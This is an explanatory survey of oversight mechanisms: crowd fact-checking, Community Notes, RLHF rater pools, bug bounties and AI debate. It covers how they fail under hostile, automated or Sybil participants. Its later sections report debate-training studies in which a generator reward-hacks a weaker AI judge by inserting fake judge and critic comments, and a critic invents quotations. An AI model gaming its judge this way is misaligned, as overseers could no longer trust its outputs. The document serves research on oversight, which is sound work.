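# Oversight Mechanisms Tested with Cooperative Participants and Opened to Adversarial Ones

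## What a test with cooperative participants can and cannot show

An oversight mechanism is a procedure that turns what participants say, rate or report into a judgment about an AI system, a claim or a piece of software. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 paid Americans rated news headlines for accuracy, and small, politically balanced groups of them agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On the social network X, volunteers choose which posts to correct and rate one another's corrections. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that only 8.3% of submitted corrections had been published by early 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

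The comparison is loose because X asks for written notes and applies a stricter rule than an average, and many of the unpublished notes probably did not merit publication. But Truong and colleagues also cite a finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it, so the open system was failing to publish good corrections too. Allen and colleagues had warned that their findings might not extend to designs in which participants choose what to rate, and that Birdwatch, which became X's Community Notes, might be more vulnerable to coordinated attacks.

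The participants in the experiment were cooperative, meaning they tried to do the task as its designers intended, even if they made mistakes. A strategic participant chooses their input for its effect on the outcome or on their own reward, whether or not it is true. Open participation lets anyone join, in any number and with any motive. A test result carries over if it still holds when the population is larger, selected differently or more strategic.

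### The parts of a mechanism

Describing an oversight mechanism requires stating who may take part, what they submit, how the operator combines the submissions, what participants get in return, and what the output is used to decide. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the mechanism keeps its name.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over a question in short alternating statements and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries only to win, and the method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

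In community-notes-style rating, a platform's users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The platform publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other support it, a principle called bridging.

Rater pools supply the human judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, raters state which of the model's answers they prefer, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model therefore learns the raters' preferences through the reward model, which can pick up their consistent mistakes along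 with their good judgment. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it as used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer method trains models on tasks with checkable answers.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in software, once the maintainers confirm that the flaws are real. The curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, to try to reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting".

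| | Who takes part | What they submit | How the operator combines it | What they get | What the output decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters and a judge | Arguments and a verdict | The judge picks a winner | Debaters get a reward for winning | Which answer to trust or reinforce |
| Community notes | Volunteer users | Notes and ratings | An algorithm looks for agreement across usual divides | No payment | Whether a note appears on a post |
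| Rater pool | People whom a company hires | Preferences between answers | A reward model learns to predict them | A wage or a fee per task | Which behavior training reinforces |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, in a public program | Reports of flaws | Maintainers check each report | Money for a confirmed flaw | Which flaws the maintainers fix |

Unlike the other mechanisms, debate is designed for strategic debaters and relies on their rivalry to bring out the truth. It requires good faith only from the judge.

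### What changes when the doors open

Opening a mechanism to the public changes how many people take part, how they join, and what they stand to gain. These changes tend to happen together, and people often call them all "scale", but a result from the cooperative test may no longer hold if even one of them occurs.

Adding honest participants should help, under conditions given by a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters err independently, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Independence is the weak point, because voters who never meet can still share errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this can happen when they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. If shared evidence misleads most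 raters on one question in ten, a very large crowd will get that question wrong almost every time, and its accuracy will level off at 90% however many people join.

Growth also makes the data sparser. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated honest raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes. They then simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes with ratings spread as they are on X, so that the average rater saw fewer than one note in a hundred. The algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition they tried. Note quality also varied more in the larger simulation, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap. In a bug bounty, the limit is that somebody has to read each report, so doubling the number of sincere reports doubles the reading.

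Who takes part matters even if the number of participants stays the same. *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a study of misinformation flagging, started with 4,404 people. Of these, 3,410 passed two trivial attention checks, and 2,380, or 54% of the original group, remained after dropouts and a few more exclusions. Such screening is ordinary good practice in survey research, but it means that the results describe the attentive half. On an open platform, the participants are whoever cares enough to turn up, and they contribute on the subjects they care about. The mix of participants can affect the results even when everyone is honest. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of helpful notes when honest raters differed widely in how readily they called any note helpful.

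The raters also had nothing to gain by misjudging a headline, since Allen and colleagues paid them a flat $2.25. The same people may answer differently once ratings decide what millions of people see. Allen and colleagues considered this danger modest, arguing that most Americans do not care much about politics and that the biases of two equal camps should cancel out in a balanced group. But the biases won't cancel out if only one camp organizes. Their recruitment method was a better defense, because when the operator invites raters at random, attackers would need a large number of invitations to make a difference. A platform that lets people volunteer gives up that protection.

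### Careless, partisan, self-interested, coordinated, automated

Some causes of bad input do much more damage than others. Careless participants click through without reading. Their errors are mostly noise, which averaging removes, although they can also share a habit, such as always picking the first option.

Participants who want one side to look good can still judge accuracy well. Martel and colleagues found, in a survey and in data from Community Notes, that more politically motivated people flagged the other side's content more heavily, but distinguished true from false content at least as well as less motivated people did. They also contributed more. MIT Sloan reported similar evidence from Birdwatch, where at least one professional fact-checker agreed with users on about 86% of 57 tweets they had flagged as misleading. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient standard,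 but the result is still evidence against the idea that partisans flag whatever they dislike. Screening out partisans could remove many of a volunteer system's most useful members.

Self-interested participants respond to the reward. A rater paid per item has a reason to hurry, and a bounty hunter has a reason to submit a doubtful report if there is no fee or penalty for doing so. They don't need to prefer any particular outcome, so a better payment rule may be enough to change their behavior.

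Averaging stops helping when participants act on a common plan. In the simulations in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020), hostile workers did more damage the more closely their answers depended on one another. Such workers may not need to communicate. Truong and colleagues simulated bad raters who acted separately but all marked down notes they thought helpful, and this shared target had much of the effect of a plan.

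Automated participants are programs, including AI models, that submit input in place of people. They overlap with the other categories, since a program's owner can be careless or hostile. The main effect of automation is that each submission takes little effort. Automation also makes submissions less independent, because a thousand copies of one model share many of the same errors and so provide much less information than a thousand people.

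One person can imitate a crowd without AI by opening many accounts, which computer scientists call the Sybil problem. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that unless a central authority vouches for identities, a participant in a computer network can always present more than one, except under unrealistic assumptions. A system can require proof of effort, such as solving a puzzle, before it accepts a newcomer, but a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the system checks newcomers at different times, the number has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new identity. Douceur also showed that if each dishonest participant can present g identities, a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest participants.

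### How few hostile raters it takes

A majority vote gives a numerical example of these differences. Suppose 101 raters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 votes are correct. On average 60.6 are, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If 17 of the 101 always vote together for the wrong answer, the other 84 have to supply all 51 correct votes needed for a majority. On average they supply 50.4, and the majority is right about 49% of the time. If those 17 voted at random instead, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

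The general rule takes one line. Let *p* be the chance that an honest rater is right and *b* the share of raters who always vote wrong. In a large group the share of correct votes is close to *p*(1 − *b*), and the vote becomes worthless when that share falls to one half:

*p*(1 − *b*) = 1/2, so *b* = 1 − 1/(2*p*)

This value of *b* is the breakdown share, the smallest share of hostile participants at which the output becomes worthless. It is about 17% for *p* = 0.6 and 37.5% for *p* = 0.8, and it reaches 50% only if the honest raters never err. Harder questions therefore take a smaller share of hostile raters to corrupt, so attackers can succeed on them without becoming more skilled or numerous. Above the breakdown share, a larger crowd is less likely to be right. For *p* = 0.6, the majority is right about a third of the time with 20 hostile raters among 101, and about 8% of the time with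 200 among 1,001.

The formula counts accounts. If one person runs all 17 hostile accounts, the attackers amount to one person in 85.

Other ways of combining votes fail at different shares of saboteurs. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a simulation with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two statistical methods that estimate each worker's reliability stayed accurate with about 35% saboteurs in the pool, while a weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once saboteurs made up about 30%. The X algorithm failed at a lower share in simulations by Truong and colleagues. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published only unhelpful ones.

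A mechanism can work despite a hostile majority if the operator does some checking. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved this for a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large cluster. Hostile raters can form clusters of the same size, but if a fifth of all raters are reliable, there can be at most five such clusters, and the manager can find a good one by personally judging a small number of items. Without those checks, the task is impossible when reliable raters are a minority, because attackers can copy their pattern of ratings and shuffle the items. The number of ratings the proof requires from each rater rises with the inverse cube of the reliable share, so halving that share multiplies the number by eight. The proof also assumes that reliable raters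 err independently.

### What the cooperative test is good for

A test with cooperative participants still shows whether the mechanism can work at all. Before Allen and colleagues ran their experiment, it was reasonable to doubt that people who had read only a headline and an opening sentence would match professionals who had researched the whole article. With eight raters per article who also saw the publisher's name, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' ratings, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. If the crowd had failed under those conditions, there would have been little reason to worry about attackers.

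The test also measures how often honest participants make mistakes, which enters the breakdown formula through *p*. For a plain majority vote, a laboratory estimate of 60% accuracy implies that the mechanism fails if more than about 17% of participants are determined opponents. If raters in the open system are less able or less attentive than the recruits, the limit is lower.

A test with cooperative participants cannot measure *b*, the share of hostile participants who will come. It also cannot measure the manipulation cost, meaning the accounts, hours or money that someone needs to change one outcome. Both depend on what the outcome is worth to an attacker and on how easily one person can open another account. Allen and colleagues estimated that a useful crowd rating costs roughly 90 cents an article, but to estimate the price of a false rating, they would have had to give someone a reason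 to buy one.

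## Debate experiments with people as debaters and judges

In each debate experiment, one debater tries to win by defending a wrong answer, which gives them a reason to mislead the judge. The judge knows less than either debater and tries to work out who is right. In the earliest experiments, people played every role, including the ones meant for AI systems.

### How a debate works

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the protocol as a game in which two AI systems answer the same question. Before the judge picks a winner, each debater can support its own answer, attack the other one or warn the judge about a bias. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train both systems by having them play it many times, as they do for Go.

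In their example, two debaters argue over where to go on vacation, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the Alaska side has no answer, and Bali wins. They never discuss flights, prices or jet lag, but if the Alaska side is good at predicting which objections would succeed, its choice of the passport is evidence that the others would have failed too. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the debaters hold a tree of arguments in their heads, and the judge tests it by following one path down to something a person can check.

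Debate rests on the hypothesis that when both sides play as well as possible, the argument a human finds most convincing leads to a true and useful answer. Irving and Askell expected this to depend on the judge. Judges who drop a bias once somebody points it out should do better with a debate than alone, but those who welcome any claim that fits their bias could do worse, because the debaters would learn to supply such claims. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, though they called this an intuition.

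AI safety research in 2019 often relied on simple tasks such as video games and simulated robots. Irving and Askell thought the weaknesses of human judges might appear only in realistic arguments in ordinary language, so they proposed experiments without machine learning, in which people openly play the role of the AI systems. A person who knows more than the judge stands in for a future system that knows more than its supervisor.

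An experiment also needs a comparison to show that the contest itself helps. The usual comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one model tries to satisfy a person who can't check its claims.

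### OpenAI's tests and repairs

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments with human debaters that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The researchers treated the problem as one of incentives. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that make honesty the better strategy for the physicist might do the same for an AI system.

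At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, which made good data hard to get even with screening. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging was not the only problem.

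The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team aimed for judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. This high target also saved time, because the team could see that a set of rules was failing without running a large statistical comparison.

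The free-text debates failed mainly because dishonest debaters could be evasive. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed a reply. Sometimes they framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that framing. The honest debater might know exactly where the flaw was and still be unable to make it the deciding issue.

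The team responded with structured rounds. Both debaters simultaneously write a short argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute.

The idea of narrowing comes from the mathematics of debate. Suppose a debater misstates the result of a calculation with about a million steps. The opponent asks for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent picks such a half and asks for the state at its midpoint. After 20 halvings a single step remains, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and the judge can check that step directly. With ideal debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in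 PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Halving works only if the debaters can describe the midpoint exactly in a text short enough for the judge to read. They often couldn't do this in 250 characters of English. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together when defending one claim, and the ice alone when defending another. No single meaning made both claims true, but the honest debater had no quick way to show the judge that the meaning had changed.

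The team added cross-examination to deal with such ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. If the copy sticks to one meaning, the honest debater knows which claim to attack. If its answers conflict, the honest debater can quote them to the judge. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class.

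Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human version relied on cooperation. When a debater gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the two sides replayed the debate from the earlier round. A debater who expected to lose could have used this rule to stall forever, and Barnes and colleagues relied on "good faith" play to prevent that. They considered the assumption acceptable because it only replaced copying, which software could do. That is reasonable for copying, but it also means that nobody was trying to exploit every rule of the experiment.

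By December 2020 the list of problems and repairs had grown, as Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update*.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | A debater can make the overall implication the next topic |
| People disagree about what makes a claim "true" | The judge compares two answers to a question |
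| A word changes its meaning during the debate | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Exaggerated certainty wins most of the time | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
| Judges are inattentive | A screening test |

A simple win-or-lose rule rewards exaggeration because likely events usually happen. If an event has a 98% chance and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the inflated figure will look better 98 times out of 100. To pass the screening test, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would be careful but still need the debate.

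The team also looked for better opponents. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people who were good at physics, skilled at argument and deception, and believed that dishonesty could win. Barnes wanted them to be adversarial in the debates but "constructive and cooperative" about the rules of the experiment. Barnes offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters but no pay to dishonest debaters, and mentioned prizes for dishonest wins only as a possible later step.

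### A flaw that neither side can find

All of these repairs depend on the honest debater being able to locate the error. An earlier case had already cast doubt on this. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. On the honest side, Barnes had good reason to reject the dishonest conclusion, since without friction it would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't say which step of the argument was wrong.

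A dishonest debater can often give a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because the honest debater doesn't know which half to challenge and can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

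A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so a judge would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Rejecting every long argument would also reject many correct ones. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too, and some had around 30 claims when the debaters had written out less than half. Judges would also have needed extreme confidence in each claim. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%.

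The mathematical results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without that assumption, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for a search to find any error, or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. They had no fix, although a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to reduce the problem.

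As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their result is therefore strong evidence that the tactic exists, but it doesn't show how often trained judges would fall for it.

### Experienced debaters and hidden stories

Other researchers used reading comprehension, where the debaters' advantage over the judge is easy to control because the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents this as a substitute for "sandwiching", which tests whether a mechanism can raise a non-expert's answers to an expert's level but is difficult to set up repeatably with real experts.

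The first results came from two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues, which reported that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and more practiced debaters. Their 19 participants were all New York University employees and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. The questions were about science fiction stories. Most earlier readers given 45 seconds with the story had answered them wrongly, while all those given unlimited time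 had answered correctly.

On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. One round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. After every round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who puts 80% on one answer scores −0.32 if it is right and −2.32 if it is wrong, before the deduction for extra rounds. This formula gives the best average to judges who report what they really believe. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their side.

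Leaderboards ranked participants by average score, and the researchers asked everyone to score as high as they could. The judges' hourly wage didn't depend on their scores. A dishonest debater who fooled a judge moved up a ranking among colleagues. That is an incentive for competitive debaters, but a weak one compared with what an outside attacker might gain.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. They inferred that more skill should make debate better and consultancy worse. This fits their results with GPT-4, which did no better as a pair of debaters than as a consultant,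 but the comparison is only between humans and one model from 2023.

Two features of the experiment make the 10-point gap a less certain forecast. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, so participants had different amounts of practice in the two conditions. Judges also learned the correct answer after every session, which let them correct bad habits, whereas supervisors of a more capable AI system will often have no correct answers to check their judgments against.

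### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge has no reason to favor either answer about an unfamiliar story. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But people who oversee AI systems on public questions will often begin with an opinion, and some of those opinions will be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19. In place of human debaters, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds in front of a human judge. The researchers recruited equal numbers of judges with mainstream and skeptical views. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

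Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy did the most harm when the adviser argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their correct answer. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the lead among skeptics could easily be due to chance.

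Skeptics were initially nearly as accurate as mainstream judges (62.0% versus 64.2%), so wrong initial answers are a better test of correction than skeptical views. After debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence but only 33.3% of those they had held with high confidence. After consultancy, they corrected 41.9% of high-confidence errors, but the difference from debate was not statistically significant.

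The choice of judges may also have favored debate. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people and chose 68 of them for the consultancy sessions. They then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, giving priority to people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also already practiced. They started only slightly more accurate than the full group, but they may have been better at using an argument once they had read it.

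Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by having each person judge only one debate. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and kept 507 across five experiments. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. Judges first chose between a true and a false general statement about the development. They then answered a more specific question, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered the same question again.

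The main result comes from 92 of the 507 people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy experiment, with 80 judges, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Judges who began with the false general belief gained most from debate, going from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer. The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the gain itself, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The final scores also differ by about nine points, which chance could produce in groups of this size.

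The best result came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer as its verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only two more groups out of 72 than plain voting, which is weak evidence for weighting. Three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would reach a correct majority about 61% of the time, so Condorcet's theorem can account for most of what voting added. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

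### How adversarial the participants were

Debaters in all these experiments tried to win, as the method requires, but they had little opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses. Such learning leads to judge exploitation, in which a debater wins approval through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. The New York students could practice for months, but they didn't know who was judging until a debate was over. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. used AI models that they had not trained to win debates, and they did not tell the models what the human judges believed.

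The judges were cooperative throughout. Some held false beliefs or worked carelessly, but none had a stake in which side won, and no debater could bribe them, choose them or join the panel under another name. A good argument can persuade an honest skeptic, but a judge who wants the false answer to win will vote for it whatever the debaters write.

Even a few such judges would matter at the 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured. If one member of a three-person panel always votes for the false answer, the panel is right only when both of the others are, which happens about 33% of the time if they judge independently. By the majority-vote formula, a large panel with the same accuracy breaks down when about 13% of its judges vote this way. Weighting votes by stated confidence would make the panel easier to influence, because a strategic judge can claim to be certain.

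Screening also limits what the experiments can show about ordinary honest judges. OpenAI's team accepted only people with perfect scores on its reasoning questions, and Rahman and colleagues kept about one in ten of the people they surveyed. If Irving and Askell were right that debate fails below some threshold of ability, researchers can't find that threshold with samples like these, which leave out many who might fall below it.

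The experimenters also decided which false answer the dishonest side had to defend. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average rather than worst-case performance. A debater who could choose among many false claims would look for the one judges find hardest to reject.

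## Debate when AI debaters are trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Training changes a language model, whereas instructing it to argue for an answer does not. In reinforcement learning, the model argues in thousands of debates before the same judge, and after each batch an algorithm makes the winning behavior more likely. The model learns to make sound arguments if those win, but it also learns to use a confident tone or write at length if the judge is swayed by them.

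Debaters trained to win can exploit the judge even if nobody involved is hostile. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility early on that a debater might discover a "bug" in the human judge, just as it might discover one in the software that runs the debate.

### Selecting persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) strengthened its debaters without training them. AI models debated questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. For each turn, the strongest debaters drafted 16 arguments and used only the one rated most persuasive. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges chose the right answer more often. Both sides were strengthened in the same way, so the extra persuasiveness must have helped the honest side more.

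This may be because most wrong verdicts after a debate came from the honest debater's mistakes, mainly badly chosen quotations, which a stronger debater would avoid. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see.

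Selection also explores less than training does. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update* that picking the best of several attempts finds only behavior the original model already shows fairly often. If a trick appears once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 16 attempts will contain it about 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach such behavior gradually, because each small step toward it earns a little more reward.

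*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success with trained debaters. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' verdicts. In the 2024 experiment, debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could measure whether judges chose well but not whether training made the AI system's own answers more accurate.

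### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, and judge exploitation is one form of it.

The Google DeepMind team used competition mathematics problems with known answers. A generator writes a solution, a critic writes an objection to it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gives them 0.75 and 0.25. One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both.

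The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. On its own it solves about 67% of the test problems. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, so the judge is weaker than the generator for most of the training. This imitates a future in which AI systems outperform whoever checks them.

The team compared debate with a baseline without a critic, in which the judge saw only the solution. To estimate the best achievable performance, they also did a run in which a program rewarded the generator for matching the true answer. The other runs used the true answers only to measure results.

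### Telling exploitation from learning

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting worse at spotting errors. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

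Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *FN* and *TN* are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts answers at random scores about 0, however many it accepts.

Suppose a generator gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers, both early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
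| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Total approvals | 62 | 88 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The early score is (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38) = 1,680 / 2,378, or about 0.71. The late score is (58 × 10 − 30 × 2) / √(88 × 60 × 40 × 12) = 520 / 1,592, or about 0.33. The generator's average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.88, but the generator solves no more problems than before. Someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

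### What the critic changed

The baseline's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then declined. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

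With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with true answers as the reward, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two.

Two percentage points is a modest gain, and the stability matters more. The team could find the baseline's peak only because it had the true answers. A developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably go past the peak.

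Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions, so the generator had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. The statistical comparison also somewhat overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

A test with a much weaker judge gives further evidence that the exchange itself helps. The team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge then stayed most accurate when the generator could answer the critic, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no critic. When the generator could reply, its solutions were nearly as accurate as those produced after training with the normal judge and a single critique. But the arguments were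 often bad. The critic invented quotations, and the generator replied with accusations and capital letters.

Instructions had little lasting effect on the critic or the generator. A critic prompted to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. When the team told the generator to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. A prompted model's behavior in a test may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves after training.

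The team also found that exploitation carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When it cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the run rewarded for matching the true answers lost much more of its gain on unseen problems than the baseline did. This is probably because a judge's blind spots are similar from one problem to the next, while a method for solving one problem may be useless for another. Even a few exploitable questions could then teach a model to exploit the judge across all problems.

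### The word limit

These results depend on a limit on critique length. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding it. In preliminary experiments without limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that solution accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues call exploitation of the judge "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players.

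Brown-Cohen and Kenton trace the imbalance to the order of play. The generator has to write a solution that will withstand any attack, and the critic can then tailor its attack to that solution. They accept some imbalance because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training and discards the critic. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, even a critic that lies is doing its job, as long as the generator learns to give correct solutions.

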